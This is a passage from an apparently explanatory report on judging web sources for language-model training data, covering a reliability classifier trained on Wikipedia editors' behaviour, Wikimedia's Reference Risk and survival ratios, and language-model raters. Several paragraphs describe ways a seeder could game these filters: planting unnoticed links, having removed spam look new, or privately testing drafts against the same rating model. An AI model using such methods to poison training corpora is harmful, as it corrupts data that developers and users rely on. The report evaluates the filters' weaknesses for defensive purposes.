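The model's accuracy was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Averaged over reliable and unreliable sites, the score was about 0.80 for English and other large editions and 0.65 for medium-sized ones, and it varied widely for small ones. Across all five topics in English, the model found 82 percent of the unreliable sites. But about a quarter of the sites it called reliable were unreliable, which is a lot for a developer who wants to use it to decide which sites to admit to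 training data.

"Reliable" here means reliable according to the English perennial sources list as of March 30, 2023. The researchers used 184 "generally reliable" sites as positive examples and 872 generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted sites as negative ones. Only 393 of these sites appeared in the English articles, while the whole collection covered 376,566 sites. Editors had argued about the labeled sites, so we don't know how well the model would rate an obscure site that nobody has discussed.

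The labels are also partly circular, because editors remove sites for being on the list and the model then learns to predict the list from those removals. Accuracy was notably lower when the model used only edits from before the list existed, though still similar to accuracy in other languages. So editors' behavior contains some independent information, but less than the English score suggests.

Some of the errors are disagreements between the list and what editors cite in practice. The model rated ResearchGate as reliable because editors keep linking to it. In biology articles, it gave Science-Based Medicine, which is listed as reliable, only a 20 percent chance of being reliable.

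### Wikimedia's own scores

Wikimedia Enterprise supplies two scores with each version of an article. Reference Need measures how much of the text still lacks citations, not the quality of the sources. Reference Risk combines the reliability of all the article's references, using factors such as how likely links to each site are to survive. A higher Reference Risk score means more risk, but developers can't use it to identify which link is unreliable because it covers the whole article.

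The service behind the risk score can also give a survival ratio for each cited site, which is higher for sites whose links tend to stay. The Phabricator developer got these ratios for the sites cited in English Wikipedia's article "Castle".

| Site cited in "Castle" | Survival ratio | Wikipedia pages | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's National Museum of History | 0.97 | 6 | 5 |
| The Guardian | 0.91 | 185,332 | 50,522 |
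| Google Books | 0.89 | 583,492 | 63,816 |
| Brill, an academic publisher | 0.83 | 3,724 | 2,209 |
| YouTube | 0.69 | 231,207 | 129,224 |

YouTube's low figure makes sense, but the museum ranks above The Guardian based on only six pages and five editors. A site with six planted links that nobody had noticed would look just as good. The article's overall risk score was 0 even though editors consider YouTube generally unreliable, which suggests that the score counts only the worst categories.

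The service's documentation advises against using it for sites that a Wikipedia edition has never cited. The developer doubted that the service could distinguish those sites from ones that editors had thoroughly removed. If it can't, a spammer's site could look new after volunteers have removed its links.

### Where survival is a poor guide

A link's survival is evidence of quality only if somebody was likely to check it. Baigutanova and colleagues found in a 2023 study that the most viewed articles had considerably better references than randomly chosen ones. A developer could therefore count survival only in popular articles, or require that many editors had cited the site. Either rule would favor established outlets and popular subjects. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their model, which may underrate specialist sites because they are relevant to few articles.

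The problem is worse in small editions. English Wikipedia had about 122,000 active users in December 2024, while Persian, still among the ten largest editions, had about 5,300. In the climate test, models trained on a small edition's own records beat random guessing in only 44 percent of those languages. A model trained on the pooled records of all languages and topics did so in more than 65 percent. But a group of editors can also control a small edition, and then the links that survive are the ones the group likes. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite research on editions where a few administrators introduced disinformation for a time.

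Even a perfect reliability score would not measure whether a page is good training text. Editors trust a statistics office for its figures, but its pages may be mostly tables. Dropping the less reliable sites would probably also make the positive examples more like news and university prose, which would strengthen the classifier's bias against pages on quilting and home repair.

### Labels from a language model

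The alternative is to stop using citations and have a language model rate sample pages, as most recent pipelines do. A seeder would then gain nothing from a Wikipedia link. The developer could also have the model rate pages for the qualities the corpus needs, such as clear explanations, instead of relying on cited pages to have them.

For MegaWika 2, Barham and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 downloaded sources, 1,000 for each language, on their five-point scale. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 pages that people had also rated. They then trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's ratings, which was good at recognizing error pages and link farms but much weaker on the middle grades. This suggests a compromise of taking candidate pages from Wikipedia's links and using a language model to remove the junk.

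Judging sources is harder for a language model than spotting an error page. The 2026 paper by Baigutanova and colleagues cites earlier findings that language models struggle to apply complex Wikipedia policies such as neutrality, and its own tests on missing citations support this. Language-model raters also score polished text higher, as the Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment found, and a seeder with access to the same model can privately test drafts against it.

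A developer who stops using citations also loses a public record. Anyone can look up who added a Wikipedia link and when, and can argue for its removal. If a language model rates a bad page highly enough to be included, outsiders usually can't see the rating, and only the developer can change it.
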